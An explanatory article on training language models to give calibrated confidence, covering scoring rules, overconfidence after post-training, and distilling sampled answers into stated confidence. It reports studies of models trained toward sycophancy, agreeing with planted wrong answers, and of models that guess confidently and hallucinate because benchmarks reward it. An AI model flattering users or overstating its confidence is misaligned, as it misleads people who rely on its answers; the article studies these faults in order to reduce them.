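# Training language models to give calibrated probability forecasts through distillation and reinforcement learning

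## What does it mean for a language model's probabilities to be calibrated?

A language model's probabilities are calibrated if they agree with what happens. Of the statements it calls 70% likely, about 70% turn out to be true. Calibration helps people judge how likely a model's output is to be right when they use it to answer questions, draft reports or, increasingly, forecast events. Researchers train models to be calibrated by distilling many sampled answers into one text that states a level of confidence, by using reinforcement learning to reward probabilities that prove accurate, or, often, by doing both.

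Accuracy does not measure calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one gives lower confidence on the questions it gets wrong, its user knows which answers to check, but if the other gives the same confidence throughout, its user can't use confidence to tell errors from correct answers. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, from Llama 3 to GPT-5.5, and found no calibration figure for any of them.

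### Measuring calibration

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster gives for a statement which will prove either true or false. For a model that gives an answer together with a confidence, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts. We can learn almost nothing about it from a single 0.8 forecast of something that doesn't happen, since one in five such forecasts should fail.

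There are usually too few forecasts at exactly 0.8 to check that probability alone, so analysts sort forecasts into bins (0.7 to 0.8, 0.8 to 0.9 and so on) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that came true. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share that came true on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, the usual fault of language models after ordinary training, and points above it show underconfidence.

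The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes a table of 85 rain forecasts that amounts to a reliability diagram. It tended to rain more often after higher forecasts, but even after forecasts of 80% or above it rained no more than half the time.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

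ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the total number of forecasts, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that came true, and confₘ is their average confidence. ECE is the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, and the best score is zero. Suppose a model gives 0.9 confidence to half its answers and gets 70% of them right, and gives 0.6 to the other half and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. ECE depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the bins.

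### Calibration and sharpness

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 30 resolve yes. Forecaster A says 0.30 every time. Forecaster B says 0.90 on 20 questions, of which 18 resolve yes (90%), and 0.15 on the other 80, of which 12 resolve yes (15%). Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because each probability they give matches the fraction of those questions that resolve yes.

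But suppose each question asks whether a particular shipment will arrive late, and the owner can afford to insure 20 shipments. The owner can use B's forecasts to choose which 20, but A's don't help.

B has sharpness, which A lacks. Sharpness is how far forecasts move away from the average rate towards 0 or 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set the forecaster the goal of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. The calibration condition is essential because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on what happened, so a forecaster could maximise it by always saying 0 or 1.

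Meteorologists would call A a climatological forecaster, someone who predicts the long-run average regardless of current conditions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness. Calibration checks can miss this lack of sharpness completely. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of a task in which the outcome varied randomly around a number that changed each round. Their ideal forecaster knew that number and their climatological forecaster did not, yet both passed the standard calibration check.

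Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a language model can also push its ECE towards zero just by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. This matters for their own comparison of two models, which they present as a difference in calibration, because a model that is right 90% of the time and gives 90% on everything is perfectly calibrated but not sharp.

### The Brier score and the log score

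A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is in. The Brier score takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), squares it, and averages over the forecasts. Lower is better. For the two forecasters it comes to:

A: (30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.21

B: (18 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 12 × 0.85² + 68 × 0.15²) / 100 = 0.12

So the Brier score picks up the difference that ECE misses.

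Brier worried that forecasters would play the system, putting down whatever scored well instead of what they believed. His illustration had ten occasions, with rain on three of them. A constant forecast of 0.3 scored 0.42 and a constant 0.2 scored 0.44, while the actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double the modern ones, and his 0.42 is the same score as Forecaster A's 0.21.)

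To see why playing the system fails here, suppose an event has true probability p and the forecaster states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the (q − p)² term depends on the forecaster's stated probability, q. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by stating the true probability, p. The other term, p(1 − p), is the lowest expected score any forecast can achieve.

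Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, not its square, a forecaster who thought an event 40% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 0.4 and only 0.40 for saying 0. A model trained on that penalty would learn to round its forecasts to 0 or 1.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the forecaster the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report gives an equally good one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with first stating this condition clearly, in 1956.

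The log score is strictly proper too. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better and 0 is the best score. (Many papers flip the sign and treat it as a penalty.) It differs from the Brier score mostly at the extremes. A Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, but a forecaster who says 0.01 for something that then happens gets a log score of −4.6, and one who says 0 gets minus infinity.

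Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scoring rules may rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose there is also a Forecaster C, who sorts the 100 questions exactly as B does but exaggerates, giving 0.99 where B gives 0.90 and 0.01 where B gives 0.15.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
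| B | 0.90 on 20, 0.15 on 80 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.99 on 20, 0.01 on 80 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.65 |

B has the best Brier and log scores. C has a better Brier score than A because C at least distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. A has a better log score than C because 12 of the events that C put at 1% happened, and C lost 4.6 points on each. A also has a better ECE than C, but ECE would be an awkward training reward because it can only be computed over a batch of forecasts, while the Brier and log scores can be computed for a single output.

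### What the probability is about

In the simplest case, the model gives a probability that its own answer is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a model writes an answer and then states the probability that it matches the reference answer. Because the model also chooses the answer, it has some control over what it forecasts, unlike a weather forecaster.

A claim inside a long text is harder to score. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a clinical note that puts 60% on one diagnosis and mentions two others as possibilities. Such a note may contain dozens of claims, some with percentages and some with phrases like "fairly sure", so there is no single answer to mark right or wrong. The paper's solution is to score what a reader would forecast after reading the text.

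A language model can also give probabilities for future events, such as whether a central bank will cut rates by June. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an event forecast as the probability that the question resolves yes, given only the information available before the moment of forecasting. This restriction is important for language models because a confident forecast may just be recall if the outcome was in the model's training text.

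These cases also differ in where the uncertainty comes from. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The year of a battle is a settled fact, so a model that puts 60% on its answer lacks knowledge it could in principle acquire. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as with the roll of a fair die, where further reading won't improve on a forecast of one in six. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count ambiguity in the question itself as aleatoric, and they observe that the standard metrics treat both types alike. Forecasts of real events usually involve both types in unknown proportions.

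Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that once the model has written its answer, that answer is objectively right or wrong, so its probability of being right is 1 or 0. The uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information or computing power. The p in the algebra above therefore has to mean something like the share of right answers among all the cases that the model cannot tell apart. Under that definition, the floor p(1 − p) can fall when the model learns more. Forecaster B scored 0.09 better than A on the same questions, so at least 0.09 of A's 0.21 was due to ignorance rather than chance.

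### Stated confidence and token probabilities

We can measure a model's confidence from what it writes or from its token probabilities. Written expressions of confidence, such as "I am 80% sure" or "probably", are called stated confidence. Token probabilities are the numbers the model computes internally for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

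Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, explained that token probabilities can mislead because they measure uncertainty about the wording as well as about the claim. One of their test questions was to name any prime number below 208, of which there are 46. A model that spread its probability evenly over them would be certain to answer correctly, yet the token probability of whichever prime it wrote would be about 2%.

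"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" finetuned GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, the stated confidence had a better Brier score than the untrained token probabilities, 0.22 against 0.37. On multiplication and division problems with one right answer, the token probabilities did better, at 0.10 against 0.16.

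Later work makes it doubtful that either signal, token probability or stated confidence, is better in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. It kept each model's answers and stated confidences fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability, adjusted for the answer's length, was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which signal had the lower ECE. A claim that one signal is better therefore means little unless the researchers say how they measured the token probabilities.

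Calibration also varies with language. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities. In English, the two errors were about equal.

There is also evidence that models have information about their own accuracy that their text doesn't express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout of a model's internal activity gives well-calibrated estimates of whether the model is right. In that activity, the direction that tracks stated confidence is nearly perpendicular to the direction that tracks accuracy (their cosine similarity is below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). If this holds widely, part of training is to connect stated confidence to the model's internal information about accuracy. Most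 users see only the text, so stated confidence is usually what matters to them.

### The training methods in brief

Supervised finetuning adjusts the model's parameters so that each next token in a set of example texts becomes more probable. The model learns to produce text like the examples, including whatever expressions of confidence they contain.

Distillation is finetuning on text that a model produced. The text may come from a stronger model, or from the same model using a compute-intensive procedure, such as sampling an answer many times and combining the results. In the second case, the trained model then produces roughly the procedure's result in one pass.

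In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function grades them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of well-graded responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)*, a textbook, stresses that this method works on whole responses and indicates which are better, without prescribing a specific response. The trainer needs only a way to grade responses, such as a proper scoring rule. Lin and colleagues said in 2022 that reinforcement learning with this kind of reward would be more principled than their own finetuning, which they chose partly because it was easier to run on OpenAI's systems.

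Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. It also trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction to measure whether a response did better or worse than expected.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as a variant of PPO without a critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If four responses earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so GRPO makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely. The usual version also divides each difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group.

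## Why does ordinary training leave models overconfident?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then uses supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated, at least in their token probabilities, but they tend to become overconfident after post-training. Researchers agree much less about which part of post-training causes the overconfidence.

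### Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities

The standard pretraining loss, cross-entropy, is the log score with its sign flipped. Because the log score is strictly proper, a model does best by giving each possible next token the probability with which it really comes next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why even imperfect training should leave a model close to calibrated. If a model gives too much probability to a whole class of texts, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the loss. A large network can easily learn such a simple adjustment, so training should already have made it.

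Early evidence came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D). In the GPT-4 report, the pretrained model was well calibrated on such questions, but its calibration was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning.

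Calibration is harder to measure for free-form answers, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. Across more than 650 tests, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer.

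Their explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument. If a model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its answers agree, it could lower its loss by moving some probability off its most common answer. But it can only do this if it can predict, before writing the first word, how its answers would divide. It usually can't do so on maths problems that need step-by-step reasoning, and the base models were underconfident on those problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only a weak plurality of the answers they gave.

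A calibrated base model can still write falsehoods. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model that gives each date a probability of 1 in 365 is perfectly calibrated, but the date it writes will almost certainly be wrong, and the sentence will not show the model's uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a base model's rate of false statements should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data.

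### What post-training does to calibration

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It takes confidence from the token probabilities of the four options. It tests the post-trained models twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base models and once in the chat format that users normally get. The table gives the ECE in each case.

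| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised the ECE of all six models, by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy also improved, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the worse calibration. The increase in ECE varied greatly between models, which suggests that it depends on how each developer does the post-training.

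The confidence models state is poorly calibrated even before post-training. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. These figures are high partly because three of every four options were wrong. A model that answered 95% for every option would have an ECE of 0.70, and Gemma 3 4B's was 0.71. Still, the base models' good calibration is clearly limited to their token probabilities and doesn't extend to the percentages they write.

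Studies disagree about how training affects the calibration of stated confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that training on human preferences worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved that of stated numbers. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the calibration of stated percentages got worse in all six models. They also found that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Moving the same answer from the user's message to the model's raised average confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence rating.

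It is also unclear which step of post-training causes the overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised finetuning, and a version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated and the other two much less so. This fits their theory, because supervised finetuning, like pretraining, uses cross-entropy, which is a proper score, and DPO doesn't use one. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU whichever dataset their developers had used, and it treats supervised finetuning as a cause. These results could both be right, because a proper score encourages calibration on the training data, and example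 conversations with an assistant differ from MMLU's exam questions.

### Raters and reward models penalise doubt

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedging, the language model will learn to hedge less, even when it is uncertain.

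*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested an open reward model on replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's...") 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. The human comparisons used to train the reward model show only a slight bias against hedges, which appeared in 5.0% of rejected responses and 4.5% of preferred ones. Emphatic language was also a little more common in rejected responses, so raters seem to penalize doubt without rewarding emphasis. Penalizing doubt may be enough to produce answers that mislead readers. In the same paper, 25 people decided whether to rely on an answer after seeing only how it began, and they relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

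Reward models are also biased towards high confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score to two copies of the same response, 0 to 3 out of 10 for one and 7 to 10 for the other. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even when the response was one that people had rejected.

It is harder to show that this bias makes the trained model worse. In Leng and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after ordinary PPO training in 9 of 12 comparisons, although they write that this training degraded calibration. Accuracy rose in all nine. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy went from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. This is about what we would expect if the model claimed near-certainty both before and after training but got more answers right afterwards.

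In that run, however, the training prompts didn't include a request for a confidence score, so the reward model had no such scores to reward. In another run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included one, and PPO with the same reward model raised ECE in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The researchers then retrained the reward model to give higher rewards for high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, this cut the ECE after PPO from 0.22 to 0.12 and left accuracy at about 77%. This comparison is much better evidence that the reward model's bias matters, because the training prompts were the same in both runs.

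Preference training can also make models sycophantic, agreeing with users whether or not the users are right. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether sycophancy training damages calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 750 steps on prompts with a planted wrong answer. The model earned +1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. Confident wording earned up to 0.5 more. For comparison, Sahoo finetuned another copy on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

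On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the trivia model and 0.103 for the sycophantic model. The sycophantic model's differences from the other two could easily be chance (p = 0.38 against the original and 0.41 against the trivia model), so this is a null result despite the paper's title. Sahoo then used 200 of the questions to fit a correction to each model's probabilities. On the other 800, the corrected sycophantic model was better calibrated than the corrected original (ECE 0.042 against 0.060).

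The experiment was too weak to rule out an effect. Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts before training, which suggests that the "base" model had already been instruction-tuned and that 750 steps were too few to change it much. Sahoo also measured token probabilities on exam questions, while the reward depended on wording, so a model could learn to sound more certain without any change in those probabilities.

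### Guessing pays

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often uses a correctness-only reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing has an expected reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, while writing "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on knowledge.

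A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%, and the 20% guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models create the same incentive. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. Developers who choose training data and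 models by accuracy will tend to favour models that guess.

The 2026 paper also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so the safeguard would have lowered its rank on an ordinary leaderboard. With one point off for each error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The researchers then put the scoring rule in the prompt, but this was evidently not enough to stop the models from guessing. Without the safeguard, and with penalties of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

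*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this account, arguing that a language model can only generate text, so it appears to guess because it can't choose to withhold an answer. But "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more or less likely. The four models in the 2026 experiment abstained more often when the prompt set a higher threshold.

A narrower criticism is that the argument doesn't show how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Its own design compares obscure but real items with unanswerable ones, which changes the honest response while keeping the model's ability about the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a version of the argument for general readers, accepts that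 evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

The incentive to guess gives a model a reason to answer, but no reason to express high confidence. In the framework of *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a correctness-only reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A model with a 20% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.2 whether it writes "20% sure" or "100% sure". The reward therefore doesn't correct existing overconfidence, but it doesn't encourage more.

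Without that pressure in either direction, calibration depends on the task. Damani and colleagues found that correctness-only training lowered ECE on the kind of question they trained on and raised it on others. Nakkiran and colleagues had post-trained models reason step by step and measured confidence by how often the sampled answers agreed. The models were underconfident on school maths and overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition-level problems. The learning algorithm can also add its own bias, for instance when GRPO divides by the spread of rewards.

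## How can many sampled answers be distilled into one text that states its confidence?

If a base model gives the same answer in 70% of its samples, that answer is right about 70% of the time, at least on the short-answer questions that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. A user who sees only one answer can't tell how often the model would give the same one. Summary distillation trains the model to put that information into its text.

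The method builds on self-consistency, which samples several answers to a question and uses the share that agree as the confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) gives the formula

confidence(c₀) = (1 / (K + 1)) × Σₖ 1{c₀ = cₖ}, for k = 0 to K.

Here c₀ is the main answer, c₁ to c_K are the other samples, and 1{c₀ = cₖ} is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The main answer counts as matching itself, so if five of seven other samples match it, the confidence is 6/8, or 75%. For a long response, the paper splits the text into claims and checks how many of the other samples support each one.

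### How summary distillation works

Band and colleagues took 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had a language model turn each into a request for a paragraph on the topic. The base model Llama 2 7B then wrote eight paragraphs for each request, prompted with eight examples that GPT-4 had written and the researchers had checked against Wikipedia. Claude 2 merged each set of eight paragraphs into one, giving each claim a confidence based only on how many of the eight contained it, without using an answer key. Finally, the researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on the requests and merged paragraphs so that it would write a paragraph with stated confidences in one pass.

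Suppose the request is for a paragraph about the band that won the 2012 Mercury Prize, a British album award. Six of the eight paragraphs name Alt-J, one names Blur and one names the xx. All eight put the ceremony in London, and five of the six Alt-J paragraphs add that the band formed in Leeds. The summary might read:

> I'm fairly confident (about 75%) that Alt-J won the 2012 Mercury Prize, though it could have been Blur or the xx. The ceremony was certainly in London. If the winner was Alt-J, the band probably formed in Leeds.

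The claim about Leeds appears in 63% of all the paragraphs but in 83% of those that name Alt-J. The summariser has to choose which figure to use and make clear to the reader what it means.

Eight samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model gives each answer. If the model names Alt-J in 75% of its answers, Alt-J's share of eight samples has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About one time in ten, all eight samples would name Alt-J and the summary would present it as certain. An answer the model gives 5% of the time would be missing from two summaries in three. Some of this noise averages out over 10,000 training examples, but it remains in any single summary.

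The sampling temperature also affects how often the answers agree. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each token with the probability it assigns to it, and at lower temperatures it picks the most likely tokens more often. Band and colleagues used 0.7, so agreement among their samples overstates how strongly the model favours its top answer. For example, if a model puts 60% on one single-token answer and 20% on each of two others, a temperature of 0.7 raises the first answer's share to 71%.

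The summariser loses more information when it turns a frequency into words. Claude 2 could reasonably describe six out of eight as "pretty sure" or "pretty confident". But in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers 52% of the time when they began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time when they began "I'm pretty confident it's". *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses a fixed list of sixteen expressions, from "certain" to "impossible". This makes the model's wording more consistent, though readers may still disagree about what "probably" means.

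### What distillation saves and what it loses

To measure calibration, Band and colleagues had another language model read each paragraph and, from the paragraph alone, give probabilities for the possible answers to the original question. The ECE compares the probability this model gave its top answer with how often that answer was right. The table gives the ECE on TriviaQA and on two sets of questions unlike the training questions, SciQ (science exam questions) and BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts).

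| What the reader saw | TriviaQA | SciQ | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph without stated confidence | 0.381 | 0.449 | 0.623 |
| Paragraph from a model with eight summaries in its prompt | 0.257 | 0.324 | 0.476 |
| Paragraph from the model finetuned on summaries | 0.166 | 0.313 | 0.389 |
| Fresh summary of eight samples | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.374 |

Without stated confidence, the reader treated almost every answer as certain, so the ECE in the first row is the share of wrong answers. Putting eight summaries in the prompt helped on all three sets. On TriviaQA, finetuning gave about 80% of the improvement that fresh summaries gave. The finetuned model was also slightly less accurate, at 61.0% against 63.7% with fresh summaries, probably because merging eight paragraphs works like a majority vote.

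In return, the finetuned model needs much less compute per request. Without distillation, each request requires Llama 2 to write eight paragraphs and Claude 2 to summarize them in a ninth. Distillation requires generating 80,000 paragraphs and 10,000 summaries once, after which a small model answers each request with one paragraph.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) says that methods based on repeated sampling take about ten times as much computing as a single answer. The delay for the user can grow by much less, since a GPU can generate samples in parallel. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1.6 seconds for one short answer and 3.7 seconds for ten samples and a summary.

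### When the samples repeat a mistake

Summary distillation assumes that agreement among samples shows how likely an answer is to be right. The fresh summaries test this assumption without finetuning, and they did badly on SciQ and BioASQ. The finetuned model did only slightly worse, so most of the error on those questions arose before distillation.

On BioASQ, 40% of the answers that readers took from fresh summaries were right. If the calibration errors were all overconfidence, an ECE of 0.374 means the average confidence was about 78%. The same calculation for TriviaQA, where 64% of answers were right, gives 75%. Accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on BioASQ, but confidence was apparently no lower.

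The most likely reason is that the model often repeated the same mistake. Samples from one model aren't independent, because they all come from the same training. If that training left the model with a false association, most of the samples may share it. Band and colleagues give an example from the model they went on to train with reinforcement learning, about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns. The model gave 25% to the right answer, the silencer, 50% to the Maxim gun, which his father invented, and 25% to "the machine gun". Since the Maxim gun is a machine gun, 75% of the probability went to the same mistake under two names.

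Given Nakkiran and colleagues' findings, we would expect a base model such as Llama 2 to do better. The low temperature, the small number of samples and errors by the summariser or reader may explain part of the difference.

Agreement is probably even less reliable in post-trained models. Kirchhof and colleagues measured how often models gave the same answer every time on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions on which o4-mini got more than three quarters wrong. Gemma 3 27B did so on 49% of the questions, Qwen2.5 72B on 18% and Phi-4 on 3%. Unless Gemma is more accurate than o4-mini, about half or more of its unanimous answers must be wrong, and self-consistency would give them all 100% confidence.

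### Training on confidence labels

A developer who has the right answers can use the model's measured accuracy as its confidence label instead of relying on agreement between samples. Lin and colleagues labelled each of GPT-3's answers with the model's accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems of the same type. They acknowledged that this makes some labels poor. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit multiplication.

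They also compared the finetuned model with a constant forecast, the single number that scored best on the training problems. On questions with several right answers, the finetuned model had a much better Brier score (0.22 against 0.34). On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153). Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as finetuning on about 10,000, which suggests that GPT-3 already contained information about its accuracy and needed little training to express it.

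Later work labels each question separately. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), the model attempts a question several times with full reasoning, and the share of correct attempts becomes the confidence label, in steps of ten percentage points. The finetuning applies only to the tokens that state the confidence, so it doesn't directly train the model to copy any answer. But correct and incorrect attempts at the same question get the same label.

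*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a similar idea on Gemma 3 4B, sampling ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The confidence labels ran from 5% for questions the model never got right to 95% for those it always got right. Cacioli had preregistered a plan to train only on questions where the most common answer was right. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all labelled 95%, so the training set had almost no examples of low confidence. The finetuned model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance.

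After seeing the first result, Cacioli changed the training to use all 2,000 questions. He measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. On new trivia questions, training raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.77. A control model trained on the same labels, shuffled, scored 0.50.

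The stated confidences were still poorly calibrated. The model wrote either 5% or 95% on 992 of 1,000 questions. It was right on 22% of the questions where it wrote 5% and 77% of those where it wrote 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. This is probably because the model always wrote the most likely token, and most training labels were 5% or 95%. If it gives a 77% probability to the label "95%" and 23% to "5%", it will write "95%" every time. The average of those labels, weighted by their probabilities, is 74%, which would have been close to the actual accuracy of 77%. Lin and colleagues used this kind of average when they tested GPT-3 with examples in its prompt.

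Accuracy also fell, from 57% to 50%. It fell by the same amount in the first version, which left out questions whose most common answer was wrong, so training on wrong answers doesn't seem to be the cause. Cacioli trained the model on its answers as well as its confidence, and training on the confidence tokens alone might have avoided some of the damage.

Cacioli says that distillation lost about 22.5% of the signal in the ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. This comparison is misleading because Cacioli computed the 0.999 by counting right answers with an answer key, which nobody has for a new question. Without the key, agreement among the samples would presumably give a lower AUROC, because the most common answer was wrong on 893 of the 2,000 training questions.

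A probe, a simple classifier that here took Gemma's internal activity as input, reached an AUROC of 0.84, higher than that of the finetuned model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* calibrates a probe, replaces the confidence in a reasoning model's own responses with the probe's estimate, and finetunes the model on the result. Unlike a label based on repeated attempts, the probe's estimate can differ between two lines of reasoning about the same question. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) advises developers to give a model enough computing time for each answer before trusting the confidence it reports, and a model trained on good labels might need less time.

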